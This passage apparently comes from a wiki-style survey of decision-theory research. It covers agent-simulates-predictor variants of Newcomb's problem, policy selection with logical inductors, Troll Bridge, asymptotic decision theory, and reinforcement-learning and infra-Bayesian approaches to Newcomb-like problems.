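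Without an oracle, the agent can fail even when N is very large. A proof about U() has to quote U(), which includes the number N. If N has no short description, writing it takes about log₂ N bits. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent searching them all needs at least about N steps, and the predictor stops before the agent finds its proof. Increasing N doesn't help, because the proof gets longer too.

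The agent can win if N is large but has a short definition, such as a stack of exponentials. It looks for proofs of the form "if A() = a and A() finishes within t steps, then U() = u", so it can choose a running time as well as an action. One such agent finds the proofs it needs, the longest of which has length L, and then checks all proofs up to length 10^L for spurious ones. Its running time grows doubly exponentially in L, so it wins when the predictor's code defines N as a stack of three exponentials or more compactly.

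Alex Mennen, also in the LessWrong discussions, proposed a similar solution to ASP itself. His agent first commits to one-boxing, using only reasoning the predictor can follow, and does any further thinking afterwards. The predictor can trace the agent's program up to the commitment and prove that nothing the agent computes later will change it. The agent can then simulate the predictor in full, learn that the box holds the million, and still leave the $1,000.

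A commenter devised two harder versions of ASP, in which the agent seems unable to postpone the simulation.

In one version, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". Its possible actions are long strings, each consisting of a proposed simulation followed by a choice. To prove that a string earns money, the agent has to prove that the string's simulation is correct. It therefore seems to have no reason to commit to one-boxing until it has finished simulating the predictor.

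Mennen answered that the agent could divide its output into parts and choose them separately, settling the last part, "one box", first and working out the simulation later. It would need a rule for deciding which divisions to consider and how much computing time to give each. It would also have to trust itself to produce the correct simulation, which might be prevented by the limits on what a system can prove about itself. Mennen therefore suggested having a subroutine that is easier to reason about produce the simulation. The need for these changes did not worry him, because he had intended his algorithm as a minimal example.

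In the other version, the simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the problem. The agent is told only that decrypting the description will reveal the rules. By the time it learns that it faces Newcomb's problem, it has already worked out the prediction. The commenter asked on what principle a UDT agent would discard some of the inferences it has already made. In one reply, Mennen said he had no good answer. In another, he suggested that the agent might use the simulation to read the rules but not to model the predictor. If the predictor could assume the agent would get the simulation right, it could skip that part of the agent's run and examine only how the agent handles the decrypted problem.

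An agent could also handle the encrypted version by deciding in advance how to use whatever it learns. It would need a policy of taking one box if it learns that the rules are Newcomb's and that the predictor can foresee this choice. To choose such a policy, the agent needs opinions about problems it has not yet worked through, and proofs alone do not provide them.

### Giving logical statements probabilities

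A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a prediction market in which the traders are programs that buy and sell shares in statements, and a share in a true statement is worth $1. The inductor sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities, so that no trader working within a given limit on computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a pattern that such a trader could detect, the trader could keep profiting from the mistake, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

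In the proof-based versions of ASP, the agent can have more computing power while the predictor has stronger axioms. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Abram Demski posted in 2017, points out that this distinction largely disappears for logical inductors, because with enough computing time they learn to trust stronger proof systems. ASP then needs only a difference in computing time. The agent can compute P_n, the inductor's probabilities after n stages of computation, but the predictor can compute only P_g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n. The predictor can either fill the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, or put in an amount proportional to that probability.

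An agent that picks the action with the highest expected payoff according to P_n still loses. It needs payoff estimates for actions it never takes, and a standard way to get them is to explore by occasionally taking an action at random. Suppose the agent normally takes one box, and the predictor has learned this and fills the box. If the agent now explores by taking both boxes, and the predictor does not foresee it, the agent gets $1,001,000. It concludes that two-boxing pays more and starts taking both boxes regularly. The predictor learns this and leaves the box empty. If the agent later explores by taking one box, it gets nothing, so it goes on taking both for $1,000.

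In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know what happens when it reliably takes an action, but unpredictable exploration shows it only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, proposes that the agent explore in ways that others can foresee. But an agent that can foresee its own exploration knows which action it will take, so its beliefs about the alternatives may again be undefined or poor. Demski therefore suggests that the agent choose from the standpoint of an earlier stage of the same inductor. The exploration is then unpredictable at that stage but predictable to anyone who computes further.

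Running the inductor for less time makes the agent more predictable but also less intelligent. Demski therefore divides the decision into two stages.

### How policy selection handles ASP

The agent first runs its inductor to an early stage m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be log n. At this point, it picks a policy, which is a program that takes the later probabilities P_n as input and outputs an action. It then runs the inductor to stage n and does what the policy says:

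```
best(n)   = the policy p with the highest E_m( U(x), given f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy(n) = a random policy when exploring, otherwise best(n)
A(n)      = the action that policy(n) outputs for P_n
```

E_m is the expected value according to P_m. The formula uses an unknown number x in place of n because n may be so large that the early market has no useful prices yet for statements about it. The expectation instead covers all the problems that would have led to a choice at stage m. The policy can use the real n later.

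The agent also has to start with a short list of policies and extend it slowly. If the list is too long, most of the estimates are inaccurate, and the agent has probably overrated the policy that looks best. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting that the top-ranked policies will do worse than estimated, and their bets correct the estimates. Demski did not work out the exact rate but thought a suitable one very probably exists.

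In ASP, policy selection works if f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n):

| Stage of computation | Who can reach it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| f(n) | Agent and predictor | The agent picks the policy of taking one box |
| g(n) | Agent and predictor | The predictor foresees one-boxing and fills the box |
| n | Agent only | The agent can tell that the box is full, but follows its policy |

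At stage f(n), the agent does not know what the prediction will be, but it has learned that the prediction follows its policy. When it explored different policies, the predictor could foresee two-boxing and left the box empty, whereas the box was full when the policy was to one-box. The agent therefore expects about $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing. Later it can work out that taking both boxes would give it $1,001,000, but by then its policy already controls the choice.

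If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time. It still gets the million, and it also takes the $1,000 almost 5% of the time, which adds nearly $50 on average. Suppose instead that the predictor puts in a million dollars times its probability of one-boxing, and that it estimates this probability correctly as q. The agent's expected payoff is then

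1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 999,000q

This is highest when q = 1, so the agent always takes one box.

The same method works in other problems where the agent would regret knowing too much. In one of Demski's examples, a creator wants an agent to plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do, and runs the agent only if the agent will predictably plant them. An agent that already knows it exists has no reason to plant them. If it chooses its policy before it can deduce that it exists, it will choose to plant them, as long as it prefers planting flowers to not existing. But this fails if the agent starts with axioms about itself or sensory data that let it immediately infer that it exists.

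Another example is counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, in which Omega uses the result of a difficult calculation as a coin toss. If the result goes against the agent, Omega asks it for money. Otherwise, Omega gives it a larger amount, but only if the agent would have paid. An agent that doesn't yet know the result expects to gain from a policy of paying. An agent using policy selection therefore pays Omega whenever the calculation is too hard for stage f(n).

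Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, asked whether policy selection differed from UDT2, an existing idea where the agent selects a program as its policy and decides along the way how long to think before selecting it. Demski replied that he could define policy selection, while nobody could define UDT2 precisely. He also said that policy selection is only mostly updateless, and that f determines how updateless it is. He knew of no problem that policy selection gets right and UDT2 would get wrong.

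Demski thinks the agent probably would not want to replace the policy it selects with another that runs equally fast, because the current policy could look up what the inductor expects the alternative to do and then do the same. But this has not been proved, and a policy might not be clever enough to look. The agent also cannot keep thinking about which policy to use once it has committed to one.

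Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". It wins in ASP only if stage f(n) is late enough for the agent's beliefs to be sensible but too early for them to include the prediction. His theory doesn't say how to choose f. Still, he thinks policy selection solves more problems at once than any other trick he knows of.

### A bridge the agent refuses to cross

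Not knowing the prediction isn't always enough for the agent to win. In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. If the agent crosses as part of its exploration, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should choose to cross, because the troll does nothing when the agent crosses for any other reason.

Demski sketches an argument, mainly due to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, that policy selection refuses to cross:

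1. Suppose the agent has a proof by stage f(n) that crossing pays 0.
2. If its beliefs at that stage are consistent enough, the policy it considers best does not cross.
3. The agent therefore crosses only when it is exploring. The troll then destroys the bridge, and crossing does pay 0.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing pays 0, then crossing pays 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing pays 0.

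Even an agent that starts out expecting to cross safely will eventually find this proof and stay off the bridge. A slower-growing f only delays this, because the early stage will eventually be late enough to include the proof.

Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering a trader that has 90% of the market's initial money and wants to cross. Demski answered that if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as someone proves it, this trader would lose its money immediately. He thought an inductor that comes to believe proved statements quickly, but not immediately, would probably behave the same way, but accepted that the difference might prevent the proof from working.

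### Choosing the strategy that would do best

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is an older attempt to use logical inductors in ASP. It relies on an embedder, a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff of an agent that uses it. *Where does ADT go wrong* describes one of the theory's two algorithms as taking the embedder as input and picking the strategy with the highest expected payoff. In ASP, a suitable embedder uses the same strategy for the agent's choice and in the program that the predictor examines, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

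With the right embedder, the agent can substitute a different strategy into a function, which is an ordinary calculation, so it doesn't have to work out what would happen if its own program returned something else. But FDT has a similar advantage when someone supplies the right graph. An agent that starts with only the code of its world needs some way to find the right embedder.

ADT chooses optimistically among candidate embedders. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* lists as an advantage that ADT gets ASP right without exploration, but also describes a button problem in which it fails. Under one embedder, the button always gives an electric shock. Under others, it gives a shock the first n times and then provides a benefit forever, for different values of n. However many shocks the agent has received, the next press brings the benefit under some embedder, so the agent keeps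 pressing. ADT also optimizes each choice separately, so it does not naturally handle sequences of choices.

ADT also has trouble with games. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) withdraws an earlier conjecture that, under some extra condition, ADT would lose only a vanishing amount per round compared with an agent that knew the true embedder. The game of Chicken is a counterexample, because a "delusion" embedder leads the agent to drive straight. *Where does ADT go wrong* suggests that the property that lets ADT solve ASP may also prevent it from working more widely.

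Demski thinks policy selection does what ADT was meant to do. The inductor's early stage replaces the embedder, since the agent's choice and the prediction are both still uncertain at that stage and the inductor can still connect them. In his view, no single embedder is correct. The same problem looks different at each level of computing power, and some levels come closer than others to what people mean by asking what would happen if the agent chose differently.

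### Keeping late knowledge without learning the choice

An agent that relies on its early beliefs about the consequences of its actions also gives up useful things it learns later. Nisan Stiennon (2018) tried to avoid this in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*. His agent combines an early stage k with a late stage n. The early stage estimates what an action would lead to under each of several background conditions, and the late stage estimates how likely those conditions are:

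```
P_n(result, given action) = the sum, over all values y, of
    P_k(result, given action and Y = y) × P_n(Y = y)
```

The background conditions, Y, must be independent of the agent's action under the early stage's probabilities, so that learning Y reveals nothing about which action the agent will take. This resembles differential privacy, a method of publishing useful facts about a dataset while hiding information about individuals.

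Stiennon's example adds a bonus to ASP. The predictor fills the opaque box with $1,000,000 times the probability it assigns to the agent one-boxing, and the agent gets an extra $1,000,000 for taking both boxes if a statement X is true. The agent can work out whether X is true, but the predictor assigns X a probability of one half. The agent should take both boxes only if X is true. If it follows this policy, the predictor assigns one-boxing a probability of one half and puts $500,000 in the box.

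Suppose X is false. One-boxing pays $500,000. An agent that evaluates two-boxing only from the early stage considers what would happen if it explored by taking both boxes. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, so the agent would get $1,000 plus, based on what it knew at the early stage, a 50% chance of the bonus. The expected total is $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes even though it now knows there is no bonus.

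If Y includes X, the agent can use what it learns late about whether X is true. If X is false, two-boxing is worth only $1,000, so the agent takes one box for $500,000. If X is true, two-boxing pays $1,501,000 and one-boxing an estimated $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes. The agent uses the calculation that helps it while still treating the prediction as depending on its choice.

Stiennon claimed a general theorem that an agent of this type could eventually do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, but he later added a notice that the post has major flaws. Y was supposed to be as informative as possible about X given the agent's action, but the theorem and the examples work only if Y is as informative as possible about X without conditioning on the action. The result also depends heavily on which facts go into X, and including a lot of them isn't enough.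 Someone still has to give the agent a suitable early stage k, and the agent selects actions rather than policies. Stiennon hoped that traders in the inductor could eventually work out Y for themselves.

### How early is early enough?

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the very start and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognize such problems. Logical inductors have guarantees about what they eventually believe, but almost none about what they believe after a short time. An agent that gives control to a very early stage may therefore commit to a foolish policy.

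In ASP, the difficulty is limited because the predictor has to be competent. If an inductor run to stage g(n) can predict the agent well, sensible beliefs about the problem are available by then, and the agent needs them only somewhat earlier. But the agent has to use one f for every problem it may face, and an f that is early enough for one predictor may be too late for a weaker one. A slower-growing f is early enough for more predictors, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies in all its other problems.

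An agent that relies on proofs is in a worse position, according to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. Suppose the agent reasons in PA, and the predictor has less time but also assumes that PA is consistent. If the predictor looks only for proofs of one-boxing, an agent that searches only briefly can win the million without trusting the predictor's axioms. But an agent that always stops that early will do badly on problems that require longer thought.

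To stop thinking only when one-boxing now is better than waiting, the agent must prove that it is still early enough for the predictor to follow its choice and that waiting could never get it the money from both boxes. The second proof requires showing that the predictor won't reach a false conclusion in the time available. According to the comment, there is very unlikely to be a point at which the agent can prove both, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor is quite likely to have such a point, since it can come to trust a stronger system without proving that the system is sound.

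The question came up again around 2024, when the researcher Richard Ngo asked why the agent should not choose the policy-selection stage in the same way. The agent would run its inductor to stage f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to use stage f(n), and use stage f(n) to decide how to use stage n. *Predictable Exploration* had mentioned a similar chain and asked for the earliest stage we would trust with any power.

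Demski preferred to look for a way to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings we don't think exist, because its early beliefs still treat them as possible. Ignoring too little may make it miss opportunities to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

Martín Soto, who had studied such chains with colleagues, agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases, but argued that they don't remove the basic trade-off. Each added stage better protects the agent from learning something harmful, but also gives more influence to a stage at which the agent knows very little. He thought the problem has no general solution, because to know which information to ignore, the agent must either have already thought about all of it, which defeats the purpose, or have been lucky in its starting beliefs. He thought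 researchers could still find an f that works well in the kinds of problem we expect.

### When two agents both try to decide first

The predictor in ASP has no interests of its own and does not try to commit before the agent does, so the agent loses nothing by letting the predictor see its policy. In 2019 Demski argued that deciding early is much less attractive when the other party is also an agent that wants to decide early.

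Committing early helps against an opponent who simply responds to what they expect the agent to do. In Chicken, an updateless agent can commit to driving straight on, and an opponent who foresees this will swerve. In the game of writing down integers, the agent can demand 9 and leave the other player 1. But if two such agents each commit to 9 before considering what the other will do, the total is 18 and neither gets anything.

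Demski describes the result as a race to make the least informed decision. Each agent wants to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own policy, and to settle its policy before the other does. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, yet the agents have to do it earlier, with less time to think. He compares this to two people who must write down their decisions at the same time without looking at each other's paper.

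Policy selection has the same problem. When two agents use different functions f, the one that settles its policy earlier can influence the other. Demski expected such differences to change the outcome dramatically but had not worked out how. He had earlier hoped that agents might learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by using NicerBot, a policy that cooperates slightly more often than it expects its opponent to. But a shrewd opponent could refuse to cooperate until the agent adopted a more generous policy, and so train it to accept a worse deal.

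The agents might reach a better arrangement by learning about each other over many real or imagined rounds. Demski thinks reasoning about other agents generally requires this kind of learning, but repeated games have many equilibria, and rational players can end up in bad ones. An updateless agent has trouble finding out which equilibrium it is in because it fixes its policy before observing how the others play.

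He relates this to the idea that fair rules are the ones people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society. A single updateless agent can coordinate its actions across different situations because it uses the same prior in all of them. But two agents that each go back to an early state of ignorance may go back to different priors, and neither can find out the other's without learning something.

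Slepnev replied that no player is best at games with several participants, because which one does best depends on who else is playing. Another commenter explained that if a game has several equilibria and the players aim for different ones, no strategy is best against every opponent. Demski agreed but did not think this answered his complaint. In a single-agent problem, one can at least say what is best given the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and he wanted an equally satisfying account for games. He suggested that an agent might learn to act as an updateless agent would, instead of reasoning from a fixed prior, but was unsure whether this would help several agents coordinate.

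## Can an agent learn to take one box from repeated play?

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against the same predictor and knows nothing about the predictor except what it observes. When the agent takes one box, it nearly always finds the million, and when it takes both, it nearly always finds the opaque box empty. It can notice this pattern without proving anything about the predictor's code.

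Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, used the repeated problem to criticize decision theory in the discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She thinks decision theorists wrongly separate learning a model of the world from using it to make choices, and then ignore the learning. The usual problem takes Omega's behaviour as given, but a realistic agent would have to learn it, normally over a series of trials. Kosoy claims that in the repeated problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives) ends up taking one box, because one-boxing earns more money.

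This is surprising because such an algorithm looks like causal decision theory (CDT), in that it treats its actions as free choices and models what they cause. But the causation in a learned model needn't be physical. The agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the million appear, and nothing it observes contradicts this.

### Why some learners settle on two boxes

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a result that seems to contradict Kosoy's claim. They study problems in which the reward depends on both the action the agent takes and its policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action. In one example, other drivers know that a self-driving car is timid and cut in front of it, so the reward for driving carefully on any one day depends on how carefully the car usually drives.

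In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. With the usual amounts of money, the expected payoffs are

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000
The best policy is always to take one box, as it is when the predictor puts in a sum proportional to p. But two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing under any given policy.

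Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate the value of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Unpredictable exploration leads such a learner to two-box, and it has the same effect on an agent that picks single actions using a logical inductor. If the learner one-boxes in 99% of rounds and explores by two-boxing in the other 1%, one-boxing pays $990,000 on average and two-boxing pays $991,000, so the learner eventually switches to two-boxing. If it then explores by one-boxing in 1% of rounds, two-boxing pays $11,000 on average and one-boxing pays $10,000, so it has no reason to switch back.

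A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that meets two conditions can settle only on a ratifiable policy. First, the probability that it takes an action it rates highest must approach 1. Second, if its policy settles, its estimates must approach the true values under that policy. If the policy were not ratifiable, the learner would eventually rate another action higher and move away from the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box with probability 1, so a learner of this kind cannot settle on one-boxing.

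A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. The learner can therefore settle on one-boxing if it stops trying both boxes before it learns that taking both pays $1,000 more.

Kosoy's claim and the theorem are compatible because they concern different predictors. If the predictor foresees each actual choice, including exploratory ones, a learner that tries taking both boxes finds the opaque box empty, so it learns that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem, since the reward depends only on the action. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because someone who reads a program's code may learn the probability of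 each choice without knowing which choice the program will make. Kosoy also noted that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits, and that a predictor that responds to probabilities is harder to learn about. Her claim about "any" reinforcement learning algorithm therefore holds only if the predictor can foresee exploration.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to be in. The only ratifiable policy, and also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that takes the action it rates highest except when exploring never gives the two cities equal probability, so it never settles.

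Bell and colleagues ran experiments on a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, while surviving in either city is worth 10. The best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found this policy. The researchers also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a loss takes away ten times as much reward as a win adds. In five runs, learners that usually took their top-rated action kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer.

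These results cover learners that estimate the values of actions. A learner that estimates the values of whole policies would compare $1,000,000 for always taking one box with $1,000 for always taking both, and would choose one-boxing. Although Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the best policy they consider, they study action values because the methods for learning them are much better developed.

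### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

To learn about more complicated predictors, Kosoy proposes using what she calls incomplete models. An ordinary Bayesian learner is only guaranteed to do well if one of its hypotheses describes its environment completely, which is unrealistic if the environment contains a predictor more complex than the learner. A partial hypothesis describes some regularities and leaves everything else open. It can be represented as the set of all environments that have those regularities. The learner judges a policy by its worst case:

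```
value of a policy under hypothesis H =
    the policy's lowest expected payoff in any environment that fits H
```

The policy with the highest value under H gives the best payoff that H can guarantee. If H is true and the learner can learn it, the learner's payoff eventually reaches at least this amount.

Kosoy illustrates this with a repeated version of XOR blackmail. A blackmailer can predict whether a house will have termites and whether its owner will pay. He sends a demand only if exactly one of these will happen. If the owner receives a demand and pays, that is therefore a sign that there are no termites, although paying does nothing to keep them away. Suppose termites come in 1% of rounds and cost $1,000,000, and the blackmailer asks for $1,000.

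One partial hypothesis is that termites come with a probability of 1%, regardless of whether a demand arrives or the agent pays. If the agent refuses to pay, this guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000 per round. Another is that there are never termites when the agent pays. This also fits everything the agent sees, but it leaves open whether a demand will arrive. In the worst case, no demand arrives and the termites come anyway, so this hypothesis guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than $1,000,000. The agent learns to refuse because the first hypothesis gives a better guarantee. An agent that always paid would lose $10,990 per round on average, since a demand would arrive in the 99% of rounds without termites.

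This method doesn't work for counterfactual mugging, where Omega's reward depends on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. The agent never observes what it would have done, so it can't learn from experience that the reward depends on it. It could learn this if it could commit in advance to paying, because it would then see that commitments bring rewards. Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time.

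### When the learner can compute the prediction

Demski asked what Kosoy's learner would do in a repeated version of agent simulates predictor (ASP). He worried that it might settle on two-boxing or never settle. It might never settle because, whichever choice it was making, a hypothesis predicting a higher payoff for the other choice would look attractive. Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on what the predictor responds to.

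| What the predictor uses | What the learner comes to do |
|---|---|
| The agent's past choices | Takes one box |
| The agent's source code only, ignoring its choices | Takes both boxes |
| The agent's code and its state at the start of each round | Takes one box and avoids long calculations |

A weak predictor that learns from past choices is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent learns that the predictor will fill the box if the agent keeps taking one box for long enough. If the predictor instead looks only at source code, the agent's actions don't change what is in the box, so the agent learns that two-boxing always pays $1,000 more.

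Kosoy described the case in the last row as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it works the same way in Newcomb's problem. The agent can run programs on a computer. At the start of each round, the predictor reads the agent's state, including any random bits it will use, and tries to simulate what it will do. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that requires too much computation for the predictor. If the simulation fails, we can assume the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

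The agent can learn the partial hypothesis that the box will be full if the agent takes one box and runs no programs that need a lot of computation. This hypothesis guarantees $1,000,000 per round. If the agent can also observe its own state, it can learn exactly how the prediction depends on that state, and so work out the prediction. But this second hypothesis doesn't specify which state the agent will be in, and in the worst case that state makes the predictor leave the box empty, so the hypothesis guarantees only $1,000. The agent therefore acts on the first hypothesis and takes one box. Kosoy assumes that nobody can exploit the predictor, so an agent cannot do better.

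The proof-based agent that loses in ASP can also calculate the prediction, but it treats the prediction as fixed and compares how much each action would add to its payoff. Kosoy's learner instead chooses a policy that guarantees a high payoff in every round. It can also learn that running a program has side effects, because a program that needs a lot of computation makes the predictor's simulation fail.

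Her argument is a sketch, not a proved theorem about ASP, and it requires the agent's ordinary thinking to be simple enough for the predictor to follow. Kosoy thinks some such limit is unavoidable. She once joked about a "predictor" whose only line of code was "return DEFECT", with a comment that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Demski agreed that an agent shouldn't care about a predictor that is too weak.

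### How much the next round has to count

The discount factor, γ, measures how much the agent cares about the next round compared with this one. With a γ of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar in the round after that is worth 81 cents.

Suppose the predictor simply fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round, and that the box is full today. The total discounted payoffs are

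- always taking one box: 1,000,000 / (1 − γ)
- always taking both: 1,001,000 + 1,000γ / (1 − γ)

One-boxing is better when γ is greater than 0.001. The threshold is the same if the box starts empty, because the agent then gives up $1,000 in this round to gain $1,000,000 in the next. An agent that values each year 5% less than the one before would take one box unless the rounds were more than about 135 years apart. The agent needs more patience if the predictor learns slowly. If the box starts empty and the predictor fills it only after 100 rounds of one-boxing in a row, γ has to be greater than about 0.933.

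Demski asked about an agent that discounts the future too steeply for one-boxing to be worthwhile. If its discount factor γ is 0.0005, a million dollars in the next round is worth only $500 now, so the agent takes both boxes. Yet it would like to commit to one-boxing in the next round, and it would prefer to have been an agent that predictably takes one box.

Kosoy thought this agent should take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If the box is full in the first round, always taking both is worth about $500 more by the agent's own measure. If the agent could make a commitment that the predictor would see, it would take both boxes in this round and commit to taking only one in the next.

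Demski accepted this if the predictor's first guess is random or fixed in advance. But suppose the agent and the predictor can read each other's code and think for a while before the first round, so that the predictor is likely to be right from the start. An agent that would take one box then gets $1,000,000 in the first round, and an agent that would take both gets $1,000. Impatience can't justify two-boxing, because the one-boxer is ahead after one round. Demski therefore denied that a steep discounter "really prefers to two-box".

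Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be reliable in the first round if the agent is much more powerful than it, because the agent could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent has no reason to do this. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent might learn this by meeting many predictors in turn, but then it would again learn that taking one box brings the million. She is mainly interested in agents that begin in ignorance, which need a γ close to 1 to have time to learn.

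They disagree about whether the first prediction should count as fixed when comparing policies. Repeated play can't settle this for an agent that has not yet met any predictors.

Demski raised a similar problem about the last round. If the agent knows that no more rounds will follow, it has no future reward to protect and takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty in that round, whatever happens earlier. The agent then has nothing to lose by taking both boxes in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. This doesn't happen with a predictor that copies the agent's previous choice, because taking both boxes in the second-to-last round would still cost the agent the million in the last round.

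### Learning from problems nobody has played

In *Logical Time* (2018), Demski suggests that an agent can gain this kind of experience by thinking. A chess player who imagines moving her bishop and sees that she would lose learns from the game without playing it. An agent facing a predictor can likewise study similar problems that are small enough to work out, including versions of the same problem in which both it and the predictor have less time to think. Demski concludes that even a game played once can be treated as a repeated game.

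The predictor can learn this way too. If a powerful agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern, a logical inductor with much less computing time can learn the pattern and forecast the agent's choices, although it may still make mistakes. Demski warned that agents can learn from many similar cases and still do badly if they consider only the payoff of the current decision.

In his 2019 exchange with Kosoy, Demski proposed a way for an agent to use such cases in ASP. The agent receives the code for the whole situation, including itself and the predictor. It spends the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems, trying to get the highest score in each. In some of these problems, an agent does better by deciding early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. If the agent notices this in time, it can commit to one-boxing in the real problem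 before working out the prediction. If it notices too late, Demski thinks its best option is probably to take both boxes. This agent has to learn when to commit, whereas policy selection uses a fixed function to set the time.

Kosoy was not convinced that researchers should judge agents by problems into which they have inserted logic "ad hoc". She also objected that an agent needs real experience before it can think usefully about imagined cases, since without it the agent could not know the rules of chess. She preferred to study a population of learners that meet in pairs for single games and can see each other's source code. The learners could then find out from experience what they can infer about a player's behaviour from its code.

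Demski agreed that the agent needs some training. He argued that experience might teach an agent the rules of chess without making it a good player, and that the agent could then improve by thinking. Kosoy later came to value his idea more. In her more recent work, agents also learn from thought experiments, and the computing time available for those experiments limits how much they can learn before acting.

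### Learners that model themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents that predict both their own actions and what they will observe. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, as in evidential decision theory (EDT). It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

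Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents' hypotheses include the true description of the world and everyone in it, their behaviour approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to itself.

An agent of this kind has a reason to take one box while its choice is still evidence about the prediction. It loses this evidence once it computes the prediction, so self-prediction alone does not solve ASP. The theorem also relies on the complete hypotheses that Kosoy wants to avoid. Meulemans and colleagues obtain these with reflective oracles, a mathematical construction that lets equally powerful agents model one another consistently, but in ASP the agent and the predictor have unequal computing power.

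Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner that uses partial hypotheses. They describe it as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, which grew out of Kosoy's work with a collaborator. Each hypothesis is a set of formulas for valuing a policy, and the learner uses whichever gives the lowest value:

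```
value = λ × (expected payoff under the probabilities μ) + b
```

Here λ is a weight, and b records value from possibilities the agent has ruled out. Suppose λ is 1, b is 0, and a policy pays $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If the agent sees heads, it adds 0.5 × 100 = $50 to b instead of forgetting the tails case, and then rescales its values. This update is meant to keep the agent's later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start, which is also the aim of updateless decision theory (UDT).

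Aryal and colleagues report that their agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and does better than agents using classical decision theories. They also report that its worst-case performance was better than a Bayesian learner's in a separate test. So far, the agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that changes between rounds. The Newcomb result doesn't test Kosoy's argument about ASP, because an agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem doesn't have to decide whether to run a computationally demanding simulation of the predictor.
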